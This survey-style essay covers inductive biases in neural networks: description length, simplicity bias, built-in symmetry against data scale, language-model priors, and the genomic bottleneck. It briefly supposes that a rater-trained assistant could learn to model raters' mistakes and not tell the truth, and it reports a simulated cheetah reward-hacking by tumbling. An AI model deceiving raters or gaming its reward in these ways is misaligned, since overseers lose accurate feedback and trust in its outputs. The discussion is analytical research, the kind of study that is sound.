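Suppose a network learns to sort 1,000 photographs into cats and dogs. The first 100 labels take 1 bit each to encode because the untrained network predicts no better than chance. After training on these, the network encodes the next 300 at 0.5 bits each, and after training on all 400, it encodes the last 600 at 0.1 bits each. The total is 100 + 150 + 60 = 310 bits. The final network assigns such high probabilities to the correct labels that it could encode all 1,000 in only 20 bits. The difference of 290 bits, called the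 regret, is the number of extra bits needed because the final network wasn't available from the start. The regret could be the same for a network with ten thousand weights as for one with ten million.

Researchers had informally treated regret as the length of the network's description, although every bit of it goes to encoding a label. In October 2026 Yang, Shi and colleagues proved a theorem that makes this more precise. Write X for the training inputs, Y for their labels and θ for the final weights. Let T(θ|X) be the probability that training ends at θ when the inputs are fixed but the labels vary as they naturally would. If training involves no randomness, then

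E[regret] ≥ E[−log₂ T(θ|X)]

The right-hand side is the average encoded length of the weights, using a code suited to the weights this training procedure tends to produce. When training is random, we subtract the part of that length due to the random choices.

The proof is mostly Bayes' rule. Regret is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the final network gives the labels to the probability they received during the prequential process. The theorem assumes that the final network's probability is at least T(Y|X, θ), the probability of those labels given that training ended at θ. For training without randomness, Bayes' rule turns T(Y|X, θ) into P(Y|X)/T(θ|X), where P is the true distribution of labels. Taking logarithms gives −log₂ T(θ|X) plus a term that compares P with the prequential predictions, and the average of that term is never negative.

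The assumption fails if the network fits the labels badly, or if the weights almost completely identify the labels. It seems hard to satisfy when training is deterministic and uses ordinary numerical precision, since changing one label will usually change the final weights at least slightly. Nobody can check it directly for a realistic network.

Yang, Shi and colleagues also derive a bound on test error, but it has to allow for which examples went into the training set, and that allowance is so large that even a network that gets every test example wrong satisfies the bound. The experiments are better evidence. Across 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss. The correlation was only 0.25 for an estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training data. In a second experiment, three networks had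 negative regret, which cannot be a description length. All three fit less than a quarter of their training labels. The researchers have not tested transformers or language.

### Small weights and short programs

Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that, in an idealised setting, the smallest weights that can compute a function reflect the length of its shortest program:

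smallest possible sum of |θᵢ/δ|^p ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

The θᵢ are the weights, δ is the smallest step between permitted weight values, and p is 2 for ordinary weight decay. The symbol "~" means the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit.

The proof converts networks into programs and back. It turns a network into a program by listing the positions and values of the network's nonzero weights. Each position takes about as many bits as the logarithm of the number of nonzero weights, which is where the formula's logarithm comes from. The proof turns a program into a network by storing the program as a pattern of zero and nonzero weights, then adding a small circuit that reads the pattern and runs the program.

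This requires a network that can run any program, which it does by applying the same layers repeatedly with unlimited memory. An ordinary transformer that makes a single pass through its layers cannot run any program, though one that writes out intermediate steps can. The weights must have a fixed precision, and the theorem concerns the best possible weights, not the ones that training produces. Convergence to the limit is also slow. For a program of about a million bits, the formula gives a sum of about 52,000, but the storage pattern in the proof needs about 387,000 nonzero weights.

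The theorem leaves open whether random weights in such networks favour short programs, and Musat found some evidence that they do not. He considered ever larger networks with independently drawn weights. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, small weight norms become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost no network ever produces any output. The result is partial, but it means the findings on Boolean functions do not automatically carry over to networks that can run any program.

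### When a network abandons a shortcut

Whether a network learns a simple shortcut or a more complex rule may depend on how much data it has. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this with a two-part code. If a rule takes L bits to describe and leaves an average cost of c bits per label, the total for N examples is L + Nc. A complex rule with length L₂ and cost c₂ becomes the shorter option overall, compared with a simple rule with L₁ and c₁, when

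N > (L₂ − L₁) / (c₁ − c₂)

They tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was at least 5. The digit's shape determined the label, sometimes with added errors. Each image also belonged to one of two hidden groups. In one group, red meant "at least 5" and green meant "below 5", and in the other the colours were reversed. Some images also had a watermark in the last column of pixels, drawn from a set of patterns that belonged to only one group.

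In the first test, three quarters of the images came from one group and there were no watermarks. Shape predicted the label perfectly, while colour alone predicted it 75 per cent of the time, leaving about 0.81 bits per label still to encode. If the colour rule took 50 bits to describe and the shape rule 2,000 (illustrative figures), the switch from colour to shape would come at about 2,400 images under the formula. The networks did start with colour and move to shape as the dataset grew. More data helped here because the extra bits needed under the colour rule added up with each image, until they exceeded the extra length of the shape rule.

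The second test reversed this. The groups were equal in size, so colour alone was useless. Because 15 per cent of the labels were wrong, shape could predict at most 85 per cent of them. A network that memorised all 100 watermarks could identify each image's group and then use colour to predict its label, even when the label was wrong. The networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but switched to the watermarks when they had more, even though the watermarks would not help with images from a new source. Larger sets of watermarks delayed the switch.

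Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The prediction was not independent of the networks, however, because Marty and colleagues estimated the length of each rule by prequential coding, using the same kind of network trained on data where only one feature was informative. The result therefore shows that how quickly a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use when several are available, but not that networks find the shortest description in any universal sense. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and they moved gradually from one feature to another where the theory predicts a sudden switch.

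If the same trade-off applied to an assistant rewarded for answers that human raters approve, more data would not always favour honesty. Suppose "say what the rater will believe" is shorter than "tell the truth" but fits the rewards less well, because raters often check the facts. More data would then favour telling the truth. But if raters make consistent mistakes, a model of those mistakes fits the rewards better than the truth does, and enough data would favour that model despite its extra length. If the two rules fit equally well, c₁ equals c₂ and, as with a universal prior, no amount of data would cause a switch. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens complex rules by supplying some of their parts in advance. If so, lengths measured on an untrained network could be a poor guide to what a language model will learn.

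## How data and compute replace built-in structure

If enough data can move a network from one rule to another, a designer might do better to build in very little and spend the effort on data and computing power. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made this case in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He points out that many chess researchers tried to put their understanding of the game into programs, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same course twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built around knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. According to Sutton, built-in knowledge always helps at first, but then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from general methods that can use more computation. He lists space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries among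 the things designers should not build in.

Others had already argued the opposite. In 2017 Brenden Lake and three colleagues proposed that machines need some of what infants seem to start with, such as basic expectations about physical objects and other people's goals. One of their examples was a network that practiced each Atari game for about 924 hours, nearly 500 times as long as the human player it competed against. In Frostbite, it still scored less than a tenth as much as the human. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in 2018 that even the game-playing program AlphaZero owed part of its success to tree search, which its designers had built in. His list of things worth building in includes objects, causality and the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

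Sutton advises against building in symmetries, but his best example of the success of general methods, modern computer vision, includes them. He writes that its networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", and those invariances are symmetries.

The dispute becomes testable if we plot error against computing power. In many tasks a network's error follows a power law:

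error = F × C^(−γ)

Here C is the compute spent on training, and F and γ are constants. If built-in structure reduces F without changing γ, it saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, whereas if it increases γ, the proportion saved grows with scale. If Sutton's lesson holds, either the general method has the larger γ or the structured method's performance levels off, so the general method eventually performs better.

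### Images, proteins and molecules

The best-known test comes from computer vision. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer, which drops most of the assumptions that convolution makes about images. It cuts an image into square patches and lets attention relate any patch to any other. Trained only on the 1.3 million images in ImageNet, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. A larger dataset more than made up for the missing assumptions. After pretraining on about 300 million images, more than 200 times as many, the largest version reached 88.6 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.5 for a leading convolutional network trained on the same images, and it used about a quarter of the computing time.

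Two later results qualify this account. Hugo Touvron and colleagues trained a competitive vision transformer on ImageNet alone, but they used heavily altered copies of the images and, in their best versions, a convolutional network as a teacher. The model could therefore learn some of the missing structure from its training data. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind found that convolutional networks matched vision transformers when both had comparable compute and enormous datasets, which suggests that convolution was no longer necessary but still did not limit performance at that scale.

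People who argue against built-in symmetry most often cite protein structure prediction. A protein has no preferred orientation, so if you rotate the input, the predicted structure should rotate with it. A network that guarantees this is called equivariant. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) notes that AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting such structures, relaxed the strict constraints of earlier versions. Its developers relied on data augmentation, here by showing the network training examples in random orientations. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) report in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* that the developers found no benefit in equivariant architectures. But AlphaFold 3 differed from its predecessor in many other ways, so we can't tell from its success how much more data or compute the change required.

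Brehmer and colleagues simulated solid objects falling and colliding, and trained two transformers, one of them equivariant, to predict where the objects would go next. At every amount of training compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, the equivariant model had about half the error of the other. Error fell as a power of compute for both models, with exponents of 0.24 and 0.27. These were too close to tell apart, which suggests that equivariance reduces the compute needed by a constant factor. At an exponent of 0.27, an ordinary transformer needs about 13 times as much compute to halve its error. However, these figures count theoretical operations. For the same count, the two models' actual training times could differ by as much as a factor of ten, partly because the equivariant model used the hardware inefficiently, and that could cancel most of the reduction.

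The equivariant model outperformed the ordinary transformer by a much wider margin when unique examples were scarce. Data augmentation closed that gap if the ordinary transformer was trained for thousands of passes through the data.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) got a result even less favourable to Sutton in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. They trained networks on up to 34 million molecular configurations to predict energies and the forces on each atom. Architectures with more geometric structure had larger exponents. The last two columns of the table below are derived from the paper's fitted exponents.

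| What the architecture builds in | Exponent for compute | Compute needed to halve the error | Data needed to halve the error, if data are the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rotational symmetry | 0.14 | 132 times | 9.4 times |
| Symmetry, using simple vectors | 0.17 | 55 times | 5.9 times |
| Symmetry, using distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.26 | 15 times | 4.0 times |
| Symmetry, using higher-order geometric quantities | 0.40 | 5.6 times | 2.5 times |

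Neither augmentation nor an extra penalty for breaking the symmetry changed the exponent, and the penalty multiplied the compute per training example by six. The ranking was the same in GPU-hours as in operations. The four architectures differ in more than symmetry, though, and every model had to fit on a single GPU, so I would not extrapolate the lines very far.

Practice in the same field is more mixed than the table suggests. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that models with no built-in symmetry can match the best equivariant ones on large and diverse datasets. The unconstrained models run faster once trained, but often need more passes through the data because they have to learn the symmetries. By contrast, *The Inevitable Transition to Machine Learning in Quantum Chemistry* (2026) cites an equivariant model of water and ice that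 was trained on 133 configurations and predicted forces at least as well as an earlier model trained on 133,500. That thousandfold reduction is a best case for one system, and the two models had different architectures.

A model can also match the accuracy of a symmetric architecture without having the symmetry. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scored models on whether their predictions respect rotational symmetry to within numerical precision. Architectures with built-in symmetry scored above 0.98, and models that had to learn it scored close to zero. The test is very strict, so a model with a low score may still predict well, but training on data alone can't guarantee the symmetry.

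The symmetry results also show that augmentation removes less human knowledge than it seems to. Someone has to know that rotation leaves the physics unchanged in order to produce the rotated copies and label them correctly, so that knowledge has moved from the architecture into the dataset.

### Language

Language is a harder case because nobody can write down the symmetries of English. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) estimate that a person needs 10 to 100 million words of language, while large language models train on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). At about 1.4 tokens per word, one trillion tokens is roughly 700 billion words, or 7,000 times the upper figure for a person. The comparison is inexact because a child also gets sights, sounds and replies, but Griffiths and colleagues take the gap as evidence that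 language models lack human-like inductive biases.

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests how well models can learn language from roughly as many words as a child encounters. Its two standard tracks allow at most 100 million or 10 million words. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), models may read the text up to ten times, with no limit on compute. In the 2025 round, the winner of the 10-million-word track for language tasks was a masked language model, which learns by filling in words hidden anywhere in a sentence, whereas most chatbots learn by predicting the next word. The winner also changed which words it hid as training went on. Other strong entries combined word-filling with next-word prediction. The training objective is part of a learner's built-in structure, but none of these changes to it is a rule of grammar. *BabyLM Turns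 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for 2026 covering English, Dutch and Chinese.

How close this comes to a child's language ability depends on the test. The organisers reported that on the challenge's benchmarks, which include judging which of two sentences is grammatical, the winning entries in 2023 outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Griffiths and colleagues, however, say that models' linguistic abilities become much less impressive when their training data shrink to human scale. Both can be true, since choosing between two sentences is much easier for a model than holding a conversation.

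Other evidence comes from languages that no human community speaks. Some linguists hold that children learn language quickly because they innately consider only certain kinds of grammar. If a language model learned every other kind just as easily, we could learn little about children from it. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small models on about 100 million words of English and on altered versions of the same text. Some versions had their words shuffled. In another, the marker showing whether a verb was singular or plural came exactly four words after the verb, a counting rule unlike anything in known languages.

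The study's findings are in dispute. In a 2026 exchange in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Bowers and Mitchell wrote that the study found only two impossible languages harder to learn than English and concluded that learners need no linguistic priors. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that every altered version was harder to learn, and that the study attributed this to network biases that suit the structure of language. Both coauthored the study, so they know what it claimed but are not neutral about what it means.

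One such bias is a preference for relating words that are close together. It helps with English and many other things, so it isn't a rule of grammar or specific to language. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that language models are compatible with innate biases, but are evidence against the view that those biases must be narrowly linguistic and absolute. I think the evidence supports the second conclusion better than the first, because a model can show that a kind of bias is sufficient for learning language without showing that children have it.

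They also question whether people themselves pass the test. In a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. But activity in Broca's area, a brain region important for language, increased over time only for the real rules. Adults who already speak a language may also solve such exercises as puzzles, in which case their success is weak evidence about infants.

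### Putting a prior into the weights

A designer who wants a particular bias does not have to express it as an architecture. Training can put it into the initial weights. The best-developed method is meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small tasks:

1. Draw a task at random from a chosen prior over tasks.
2. Copy the network's current initial weights and train the copy on a few examples of the task.
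3. Test the copy on further examples of the same task.
4. Adjust the initial weights so that a copy would have done better, and go back to step 1.

Bent coins show why this works. Suppose half the coins in the practice set land heads 80 per cent of the time and the other half 20 per cent. The network sees a new coin land heads once and has to predict the next toss. The coin is now four times as likely to be the first kind as the second, so the right answer is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The network learns this answer without being given the calculation, because among practice coins whose first toss was heads, the second was heads 68 per cent of the time, and predicting that frequency gives the lowest average loss. The practice tasks determine the prior, so if the practice coins had landed heads 60 or 40 per cent of the time, the same procedure would have taught the network to answer 0.52.

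Thomas McCoy and Tom Griffiths used meta-learning to give a network a prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. The network could then learn a new language from a few examples, a task usually left to Bayesian models with hand-written symbolic rules. In a review that describes this work, Griffiths, Lake and their colleagues argue that pretraining can give networks biases quite unlike those of untrained ones. This is a considerable concession from Lake, who had argued for building such structure in, though he and his coauthors still think symbolic systems describe the problems that minds have to solve.

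A simpler route is pre-pretraining, in which a language model trains briefly on artificial data before it sees any ordinary text. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) used strings of brackets in which every opening bracket eventually closes but different types may cross, as in ([)]. With this pre-pretraining, a model with a billion parameters needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach a loss that otherwise took 1.63 billion, or 33 per cent fewer. Each token of brackets replaced about 17 tokens of text. Random strings made the model worse, so the structure of the brackets mattered. The rule that generates the brackets takes a few lines of code, which together with the training procedure specify a bias spread over a billion weights.

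Newer experiments give reason to doubt that saving. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced a gain of 5.4 per cent from a related method that trains on simulated grids of cells. Changing only the scale of the random numbers that first represent each token then improved the model without pre-pretraining by 9.0 per cent, and the models with and without pre-pretraining became indistinguishable. Pre-pretraining did help when the artificial data was added to only 50 or 100 million tokens of ordinary text, but the benefit had disappeared by a billion tokens. When they fixed total compute, using it all on ordinary text was always at least as good for predicting text, even if the model had to read the same 100 million tokens repeatedly.

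Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, found a more durable benefit. Their model with 3 billion parameters averaged 62.3 on a set of benchmarks after 63 billion tokens of ordinary training, while the version without brackets averaged 62.0 after 84 billion. But they measured benchmark scores instead of loss, and did not vary how they drew the initial weights, which is where Stern and colleagues found the weakness. Grammar did not reliably improve, but the model got better at finding and copying something from much earlier in a text. Matching a closing bracket to its opening one needs the same skill, so the researchers seem to have guessed wrong about which prior they were installing.

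In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) isolated the mechanism, this time in models pre-pretrained on natural language. Most of the early benefit came from an induction circuit. If "Okafor" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, this circuit leads the model to predict "Okafor" the next time it reads "Mrs". The circuit needs one component to record which token came before each position, and another to use those records to find the earlier match and copy what followed.

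They copied the circuit, along with the network's first layer, into an otherwise random network. After 30 million words of English, this recovered 79 per cent of the full benefit. They then wrote a version by hand, using a few statistics from the trained network but none of its weights, and it recovered all of it:

| Starting point | Perplexity after 30 million words (lower is better) |
|---|---|
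| Random weights | 88.4 |
| Fully pre-pretrained network | 70.9 |
| Random weights plus hand-built circuit | 70.5 |

The network with the hand-built induction circuit began with lower perplexity, meaning it was less uncertain about the next token, than a network that started with random weights. The second network formed its own induction circuit after about 15 to 30 million words, and most of the difference then vanished. This is a very clear example of data replacing built-in structure, and it also shows how specific a useful prior can be. But nobody could build the circuit by hand until someone had trained a network and examined its internal workings.

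### Where more data cannot help

Data can outweigh a prior only when the intended rule fits them better than competing rules do, as happened when the digit classifiers switched from using colour to using shape. Such data are much easier to get for some rules than for others.

Rotation is an easy case because physics determines the correct answer for every rotated copy, so an engineer can generate as many informative examples as the network needs. Induction is also easy because ordinary text contains constant repetition. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) suggests where the limit lies. Its model trained only on data the model itself generated, and its predictions of natural data still improved with compute. But facts about a particular world, unlike regularities common to many worlds, have to come from contact with that world, and these facts include what a particular group of people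 want.

Developers cannot label the examples that would be informative for training an assistant to tell the truth even where no rater can check. They also have no equivalent of rotating an image, which would be a way to turn a checkable question into an uncheckable one whose right answer they already know.

When training examples fit more than one rule, other parts of the learner determine which rule it learns. For example, turning "The guest can stay" into "Can the guest stay?" fits both "move the first auxiliary verb" and "move the main clause's auxiliary verb". The two rules give different results for "The guest who has arrived can stay", where the first produces the ungrammatical "Has the guest who arrived can stay?" Futrell and Mahowald recount that recurrent networks trained on ambiguous examples like these learned the wrong rule, based on word order. In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues used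 the same training dataset with a different objective, and their models learned the right rule. They could tell that the new objective worked because any English speaker can check the answers.

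## How much of a brain a genome can specify

Data can replace built-in structure only if the learner has time to collect it, and many animals lack that time. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt from the start. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate, and that animals learn quickly because their brains are already highly structured at birth.

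Burrowing is one of his examples. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Mice also react defensively to looming shapes, which may protect them from birds of prey. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues) cites stronger evidence from an experiment in which researchers blocked all neural activity in fish during development, so the fish could not learn from experience. As soon as the activity returned, the fish could swim and respond to what they saw.

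Zador argues that innate abilities evolve because they give animals a head start. Suppose one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth, while a competitor starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. The competitor will lose more of its young and breed later. Learning is still worthwhile when conditions vary too much for an inherited answer to work. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

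Zador does not count behaviours, so his use of "most" rests on the examples he chose. They are convincing for insects and other short-lived animals, but less so for humans, whom he calls an outlier because we spend so long learning. Even a modest set of innate abilities has to fit in an animal's genome, whose information capacity is small compared with the number of connections in a large brain. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

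### Why a genome cannot list the connections

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. A table that records which neurons connect, with one row and one column per neuron, needs one bit per entry, or 302² = 91,204 bits. The worm's genome has about 10⁸ base pairs. Each pair is one of four possibilities, so it holds at most 2 bits, and the genome could hold more than 2,000 copies of the table.

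A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least 1,000 connections. Most pairs of neurons don't connect, so listing the connections takes fewer bits than filling in a table of every possible pair. The list has at least 10¹⁴ connections, and each takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37, bits to identify its target neuron.

| | *C. elegans* | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | 10¹¹ |
| Capacity of the genome | 2 × 10⁸ bits | 6 × 10⁹ bits |
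| Bits needed to record the connections | 9 × 10⁴ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Capacity divided by bits needed | about 2,200 | about 1/600,000 |

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) reach a similar estimate of at least 10¹⁵ bits to specify the cortex alone.

Listing the connections more efficiently would not close the gap. If every neuron connected only to some of its 10,000 nearest neighbours, each target would take 13 bits instead of 37, but the list would still be about 220,000 times too long for the genome. A bigger genome would not help much either. The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, yet it could hold less than a ten-thousandth of the human list at 37 bits per target.

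By this arithmetic, a genome is too small to list a brain's connections, but it may still be able to specify an intricate brain. Its 6 × 10⁹ bits can distinguish at most 2^(6 × 10⁹) wirings, a tiny share of the possible ones. Nearly all the others have no pattern, like the million coin tosses that no program can shorten. A wiring with a pattern can have a very short description. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Real brains seem to use richer rules of this kind. Growing nerve fibres can find their targets by the proteins on cell surfaces, and many brain regions repeat one small circuit many times.

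One of Zador's examples of a short rule is an instruction to find the network that plays Go best, given the rules of the game. This instruction specifies an excellent player without describing how it plays. It can be so short because description length doesn't include the computation needed to carry it out. A genome could likewise specify a way of learning and leave the learning itself to happen during the animal's lifetime.

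### A small network that generates a large one

Simple wiring rules produce grids and repeated modules, but it isn't obvious that they can produce a circuit that does something as specific as spinning a web. Shuvaev and colleagues tested a version of this question with artificial networks. A large network does the task, and a much smaller "genomic" network holds the rules for wiring it. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecular tags that neurons carry. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Training alternates between the two networks:

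1. Give the large network random weights and train it briefly on the task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's weights from the labels.
3. Replace all the large network's weights with the small network's outputs.
4. Train the large network briefly again, and return to step 2.

After 500 rounds, the researchers generated the large network one last time and tested it without any further training.

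| Task | Weights and biases in the large network | Same, in the small networks | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of a trained, uncompressed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

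Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, accuracy fell to that level, so the small network had stored a particular arrangement of weights, not just a suitable range of values.

These ratios depend on how many more parameters the large network had than it needed. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, trained a linear classifier with 7,840 weights to 93 per cent accuracy on the same digits. The 1,973 numbers in the small network are a 322-fold compression of the large network, but only a fourfold compression of that classifier. The method did better on a video game, BeamRider, where a network with 3.3 million parameters still played very well after about 3,500-fold compression.

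The researchers had hoped that compression would extract features useful for related tasks, but a network generated for digits learned to classify pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) somewhat more slowly than one with random weights. On CIFAR-10, the small network had stored much of the solution, so the network it generated started well ahead. The researchers were also disappointed that this generated network then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same accuracy.

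Evolution can still favour a head start on its own. In a simple model from the same study, an animal survives each step with probability 1 − α(1 − c), where c is its accuracy and α is the chance that a mistake is fatal. With α = 0.1 and no learning, an animal has a 94 per cent chance of surviving ten steps if it is right 94 per cent of the time, and a 39 per cent chance if it is right 10 per cent of the time.

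Transfer did work between more closely matched tasks. Training on photographs of house numbers took about one pass through the data, instead of about 20, when it started from a network generated for CIFAR-10. Copying all the original weights worked equally well but required transferring 92 times as many numbers. Transferring only the first two layers also helped, but transferring only the last two made learning slower than starting from random weights. The early layers apparently hold features common to many images, while the later ones are specific to the categories in the training set.

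One experiment bears more directly on safety. A simulated cheetah earned reward mainly for moving forward quickly. After ordinary training it often tumbled along on its head or slid on its back, which earned as much reward as running. Networks generated with 4.9-fold compression ran conventionally, and they adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by 50 per cent. Shuvaev and colleagues conclude that compression discouraged reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one simulated body and a few training runs. Running was apparently the more regular way to move, and compression might have favoured tumbling if that had been more regular.

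### Models closer to real development

Shuvaev and colleagues did not intend their small network as a realistic model of how brains grow. Barabási and colleagues use a formula with a more direct biological meaning:

W = X O Xᵀ

Each row of X records how strongly one neuron expresses each gene, and O records how strongly each pair of genes promotes a connection. The product W = XOXᵀ gives the weight between every pair of neurons. For 1,000 neurons and 10 genes, X has 10,000 entries and O has 100, while W has a million.

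Most of that description is still a list with an entry for every neuron. To remove the list, the researchers placed the neurons on a grid and let each gene's expression fade with distance from a centre. Each gene then needs three numbers, two for the position of its centre and one for its spread. The 1,000 neurons take 30 + 100 = 130 numbers, and a million neurons would take no more. With this method, a network for the MNIST digits, compressed roughly 4,000-fold to about 150 numbers, exceeded 80 per cent accuracy before any direct training of its weights.

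They also found that a compressed genome can help with learning if it is selected for that. They scored each candidate genome on how well its network distinguished five unfamiliar written characters after one example of each and two training steps. Accuracy was 89.5 per cent for an uncompressed network, 90.5 per cent for one compressed 10-fold, and 83.2 per cent for one compressed 1,000-fold. Shuvaev and colleagues had optimised for performance at birth, which may be why their networks gained only a head start.

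Real genomes do not determine a brain exactly, and Lachi and colleagues built this into their model. Their genome sorts neurons into types and gives a range of likely weights for connections between each pair of types. Development then draws the individual weights at random. This method did worse than the deterministic method of Shuvaev and colleagues at low compression but better at high compression. Networks from the same genome also varied widely in how well they controlled a simulated four-legged body with either normal or longer legs. This variety makes a population more likely to include a few members that suit a changed environment.

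An animal must also survive while its brain is still growing. Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026), in *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, gave a wiring generator the animal's age as an extra input. They tested it on simulated animals that had to follow moving stripes or swim towards a light as their brains gained neurons and changed shape. Generators optimised only for the youngest or the oldest brain generally failed at other ages, but optimising for three ages was often enough to cover the ages in between. The researchers decided when and where each neuron appeared, so the generator specified only part of what a genome must specify.

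*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) examines how the size of the generator should grow with the difficulty of the task. In one task, a network receives a stream of ones and zeros and outputs whether the last n digits contain an odd number of ones, for every n up to some limit N. The network is a chain of near-identical modules, with one more module for each increase in N. Training the connections between modules directly takes a number of parameters proportional to N × M², where M is the number of neurons in a module. With M = 80 and N = 40, that is about 243,000 weights. A small generator can produce each weight from the positions of the two neurons it connects and the module's number. The generator's size hardly changed as N grew.

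The generated networks also withstood random changes to their weights better than directly trained ones, especially when the modules were small. However, training was less dependable because some generators took much longer than others to start improving, depending on their initial weights.

The generator could stay small because the task repeats the same step. Checking 31 digits means checking 30 and then combining the result with one more, so the connections into one module can closely resemble those into the next. A generator for a vocabulary is unlikely to stay small in this way, because knowing 30 words gives almost no information about the thirty-first.

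### What the limit means for designers

One premise of the general argument against safety-relevant priors is that only a few bits can be built into a learner before it learns, because a genome lacks the room and a designer does not know what to write. The genomic bottleneck supports that premise less than it might seem to.

The human genome's 6 × 10⁹ bits are an upper bound on what a person inherits through DNA. Biologists estimate how much of the genome is useful by looking for constrained positions, where natural selection tends to remove changes. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) gives its estimate in the title. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* puts the share at about 13 per cent, with 3.53 per cent showing the strongest signs of constraint. That 3.53 per cent is about 100 million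 base pairs, the size of the worm's entire genome, and it has to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain. It can hold 2 × 10⁸ bits, or 25 megabytes, enough for about 3,000 copies of the small network that recognised digits with 94 per cent accuracy, at 32 bits per number. A genome is tiny compared with a list of the brain's connections, but it has plenty of room for preferences that have short descriptions.

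DNA is not the only source of the information in a brain. A genome can build an animal only inside a cell that can read it, so its length is a description length conditional on a working egg. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) also points out that developmental noise and the environment affect the wiring in ways that nobody could predict from the genome alone. Noise lengthens the description of any one finished brain without adding knowledge about the world. The environment does add knowledge, including the faces an infant sees and the language it hears, and the genome's capacity does not limit how much it can add.

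AI developers have no comparable limit on file size. A network with 100 billion weights at 16 bits each takes 200 gigabytes, about 270 times the capacity of the human genome, and developers can copy every weight into the next system. Zador notes that transfer learning in artificial networks usually starts from all or most of an earlier network's weights, whereas animals pass on far less information.

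Designers could still impose a bottleneck, and in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, including Zador, propose doing so as a safety measure. They would train successive generations of AI agents on tasks that follow the order of evolution, from basic movement to cooperation, and pass what each generation learns to the next through a compressed genome. They expect compression to filter out "alien errors" that no person or animal would make, such as labelling a cow on sand as a camel. They also hope that agents with this history will share enough basic social behaviour with us to be easier to align, as dogs are.

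These are expectations that they have not yet tested. The camel example also shows a weakness in the proposal, because compression alone could preserve the error. "Sand means camel" may well be a shorter rule than any description of a camel's shape, just as colour was a simpler rule than shape for the digit classifiers that Marty and colleagues trained. The proposed order of tasks is meant to prevent this, since an agent that has learned to track moving animals against changing backgrounds should rely less on the background.

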